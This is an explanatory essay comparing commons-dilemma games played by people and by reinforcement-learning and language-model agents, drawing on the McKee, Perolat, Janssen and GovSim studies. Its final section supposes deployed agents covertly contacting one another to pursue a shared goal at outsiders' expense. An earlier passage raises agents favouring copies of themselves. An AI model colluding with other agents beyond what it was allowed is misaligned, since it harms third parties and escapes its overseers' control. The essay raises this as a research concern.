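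The best evidence that reputation mattered to people is a questionnaire in which their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.03 on a seven-point scale in the identifiable condition and 1.82 in the anonymous one. But identifiability also makes it easier to notice that nobody is at the river, or to "ticket" the right player, which reduces that player's score. A condition that displayed only the group's total cleaning would help to separate the effect of caring about reputation from the effect of knowing that the river needs work.

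### Two different versions of the game

People and agents played by different rules. McKee and colleagues used established settings for the agents and changed those settings for people, who react differently.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Highest chance of an apple regrowing, per step | 3% | 6.7% |
| Pollution at which apples grow fastest | 0% of the river | 30% or less |
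| Pollution at which apples stop growing | 32% | 60% |
| Cost of giving a ticket, and of receiving one | 1 and 50 | 4 and 40 |

With 30% of the river polluted, an apple in the agents' game regrows with a probability of 0.03 × (0.32 − 0.30)/0.32, or about 0.002 per step. In the people's game the probability is 0.067, about 36 times as high, so people could leave the river fairly dirty and still have plenty of apples. This alone could explain why being identifiable made less difference to their return. The similar absolute gains, 265 points for agents and 245 for people, are therefore probably a coincidence.

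The researchers did check that the people's version was still a dilemma. They classed a player as a cooperator in an episode if the player cleaned for at least 76 steps, and then counted apples:

- When everyone cooperated, each player collected 372 apples on average.
- A lone defector among cooperators collected 466.
- When everyone defected, each collected 110.
- A lone cooperator among defectors collected 150.

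These payoffs, like those in Chicken, contain greed but no fear. Hughes and colleagues' diagrams for agents had the same pattern. The two versions therefore pose the same type of dilemma, which is enough to compare the directions of effects but not their sizes.

The agents and people differed even more in experience than in the rules they played under. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, the equivalent of 100,000 episodes, while people had six tutorials and 14 episodes. The study compares how people and trained agents behave, but it provides little evidence about whether they came to behave that way by a similar process.

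### Commons experiments with people

Perolat and colleagues use their orchard game to make a bolder claim about process, that trial and error may be enough to save a commons. Their game resembles one that Marco Janssen, Elinor Ostrom and others have used in the laboratory for years. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010), 165 people in groups of five harvested tokens from a shared grid, where tokens regrew faster if more remained nearby. Each group began with 210 tokens and could collect about 665 in four minutes if it harvested carefully.

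Each group played six four-minute periods. In three of them, depending on the treatment, players could chat by text beforehand, pay one token to fine another player two, or do both. In the other three they could do neither. Groups that began without chat or fines emptied the grid within about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods. The researchers estimated that chat raised a group's harvest by 92 tokens per period, compared with a base of 298. The estimate for fines alone was 4 tokens, not distinguishable from zero.

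People without chat did more damage with practice, as did Perolat and colleagues' agents, which destroyed the orchard once they had become good at harvesting. The agents then recovered because they learned to shoot one another, whereas fines did not rescue the human groups. But the beam is a different kind of punishment from a fine. Ten hits remove an agent for a quarter of an episode, which gives the apples time to regrow, while a person who has lost two tokens can carry on harvesting. Perolat and colleagues defend the beam as more realistic because it acts within the game instead of only on the score.

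The laboratory results can't confirm or refute the claim about trial and error, because the human groups played for only 24 minutes. The agents began to recover after about 1,500 episodes, which would take people 100 hours at four minutes an episode. The simulation is best read as a proof that a mechanism can work, which is close to how its authors present it.

In both lines of research, excluding others can also protect a resource and increase inequality. When Perolat and colleagues let only one of 12 agents fire the beam, that agent took over a territory and harvested it sustainably, while the other 11 generally depleted the rest of the map. On maps divided by walls, returns were less equal when each region had a single entrance, because the first agent to learn to guard a region could keep most of the reward.

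In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), people played a round with open access to a grid, then could pay to split it into private plots. The split took effect if a majority paid, and about half the participants did. Groups earned more in the final round, after open access had returned, but their members' earnings were less equal. Agents and people thus show the same broad association between exclusion and inequality, although the agents established their territories by force and the people voted for theirs.

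### What the games leave out

Judging by the experiments, the orchard model's most important omission is communication. In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) observed people making informal rules when they could speak face to face. Perolat and colleagues note that these groups often divided the resource into territories. In Janssen, Tyson and Lee's *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* (2014), groups in one treatment averaged 271 tokens per period without chat and 480 once they could chat before harvesting. Other groups could chat only while harvesting, so messaging took time away from harvesting. Chat still helped these groups, but significantly less. A simulation in which agents can send messages without losing time could therefore overstate how much communication helps a fishing community whose members have to travel to meetings.

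Most simulated commons also have fixed rules. Lobster fishers in Maine protected their catch by making their own strong rules. The cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed in the early 1990s under a national government that did not limit fishing enough and subsidised new boats. Agents that can only move, pick and shoot can neither make their own rules nor set government policy. Perolat and colleagues add that their agents cannot bargain, build consensus or appeal to local officials.

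People who share a real commons also have relationships outside it. They may be relatives, creditors or old rivals, and they will meet again. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues report that experiments with villagers in Colombia, who knew one another, replicated the core findings from American laboratories. Across a wider range of field sites, results resembled those of students on average, but they varied much more and depended on the local setting. The average pattern from simple games therefore holds fairly well outside the laboratory, but predicting how one particular village will behave would require information that the game does not contain.

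The argument for leaving things out is that a model is useful because it is simpler than what it models. If a simulated fishery had laws, families and village politics, nobody could tell which of them had kept the fish stock from collapsing. Perolat and colleagues call their approach reductionist and do not claim that it is more realistic than ordinary game theory. They argue that their agents' occasional success raises the question of how much of people's mental sophistication a commons requires, given that other organisms also manage common resources.

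This defence works for only some conclusions, and researchers can test it by restoring an omitted feature and checking whether the conclusion changes. In the 2010 experiment, punished players who had been able to chat slowed their harvesting, while punished players who had been unable to chat behaved no differently from anyone else. A fine is hard to interpret when nobody can explain what it was for. A model without talk is therefore a poor guide to how fines work among people who can talk, but it can still show that restraint sometimes emerges without talk.

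### From small trained policies to language models

The networks in these studies are tiny by current standards. Perolat and colleagues used networks with two layers of 32 units, each trained only in the orchard game. Many AI agents that companies now deploy are built on language models, which have been trained on an enormous amount of text before they are given the game and can discuss it.

Some findings about an environment should carry over to language models. If the code lets agent 1 reach every contested apple first, a language model playing agent 1 will have the same advantage. Findings about learning, such as how long agents take to discover defection or which private conventions they form, are much less likely to transfer. But training language models by reinforcement learning can reproduce some familiar results, such as the mutual defection between ordinary learners in the opponent-shaping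 experiments.

A reinforcement-learning agent's reward determines what it learns to do, so researchers can identify its incentives by checking the payoffs. This is harder with a language model that has not been trained in the environment, because it usually gets its goal from the prompt. Whatever the payoffs are, it may hold back in a commons because the prompt sounds like an appeal to fairness, or because its developers trained it to be considerate. Researchers therefore need to vary the wording of the goal and check that the model pursues the score before they interpret restraint as cooperation.

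### GovSim and later tests

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, which puts language-model agents in three dilemmas over a shared resource. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each simulation has five agents, each running a separate copy of the same model. By the study's definition, the agents cooperate if they keep harvesting without exhausting the resource.

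*Cooperate or Collapse* found that only the largest and most capable models could sustain a shared resource, and the best had a survival rate below 54%. It also found that communication was key to success, as it was for people in laboratory experiments. The models tested date from 2024 and newer ones have overtaken them, so these figures do not represent the current limit.

A low survival rate can result from bad arithmetic rather than greed. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents can safely take 10 tonnes each. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. The next month 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. Each agent could have intended to conserve the fish but miscalculated its safe share by two tonnes.

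In one GovSim condition, the prompt states the largest amount that everyone could take without shrinking the resource (10 tonnes in the example) before an agent chooses its harvest. If groups survive more often with this sentence, part of the original failure was probably that agents did not work out the consequences of their choices. The sentence may also work as a moral hint, since it prompts the agent to imagine everyone acting alike. Giving the same figure as a plain fact about fish growth, without mentioning what everyone takes, would help separate the two effects.

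GovSim also uses five copies of one model, which makes it a form of self-play. The copies may reason alike and reach the same figure without actually agreeing on it, much as the agents in DivvyBench coordinated through the order of a list. Groups that mix models from different developers would better represent deployment, where an agent's partners may belong to other people or organizations.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) addresses generalisation more directly, through a contest built on Concordia, a software library for simulating agents that interact in ordinary language. Several people behind the Melting Pot contest and its later analysis contributed to this work. The questions about the earlier contest also apply here: whether an entry can score highly by making its partners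 worse off, and whether entries can recognise and favour agents like themselves.

More recent studies add some of the institutions that simple commons games lack. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-governance in a GovSim commons using rules that a program can execute. It cites a 2025 study of sanctions and 2026 studies of reputation and elected leaders, among other work. These designs bring the simulations closer to the laboratory experiments in which people could choose their rules. They also make it harder to tell whether a model has worked out a good institution or reproduced one from its training data.

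### Games that the models have read about

The training data of language models almost certainly includes many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat and the tragedy of the commons, so a model that recognises the game can repeat the recommended answer without working it out. Models can also repeat published findings about people. If simulated villagers cooperate more after a discussion, the model may be reproducing such a finding, and the match with human data would then not be independent evidence.

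Changing the names and the story can test whether a model is repeating a memorized answer, but a capable model may still recognize the game. A more informative test is to change the game so that the familiar answer is wrong. If the fish in the example grow by only 25% a month, the safe harvest falls from 10 tonnes per agent to 4, and an agent that has learned to leave half the fish will now ruin the lake. Similarly, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, raising R to 5 turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator, so an agent that still defects because "defection is always best" is repeating a memorized answer.

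Researchers should run the familiar and altered versions with the same prompts and compare the results. A model that does well in both is probably responding to the payoffs. If it does well only in the familiar one, its score there is poor evidence that it can cooperate in new situations. Environments that generate their own rules, such as OpenSocialJax, can supply many altered versions, though a model may still associate their apples and rivers with published games.

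How much a language model's prior exposure to these dilemmas matters depends on what researchers claim. People have heard of the dilemmas too, and the participants in McKee and colleagues' study came from a psychology department's pool. A deployed agent will also have learned about them in training, so testing it with that knowledge intact is reasonable if the aim is to predict its behaviour in familiar situations. Prior exposure is a much more serious problem when researchers use language models as stand-ins for people or claim that cooperation emerged from the interaction itself.

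### Behaviour outside the benchmark

A benchmark fixes in advance which agents take part, what they can do and whose reward counts, but deployed agents may not stay within such limits. For example, several agents meant to work separately might find a way to contact one another and pursue a shared goal at other people's expense. They would be cooperating, but their return in a benchmark would not measure the unplanned contact or the harm to outsiders.

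To support a claim about deployed systems, researchers need to observe agents with the tools, permissions and partners they will have in deployment. Besides whether the task succeeds, they should record whom the agents contact and who is made worse off. An agent that scores well in Cleanup may also cooperate well in deployment, but researchers have to observe it there to find out.
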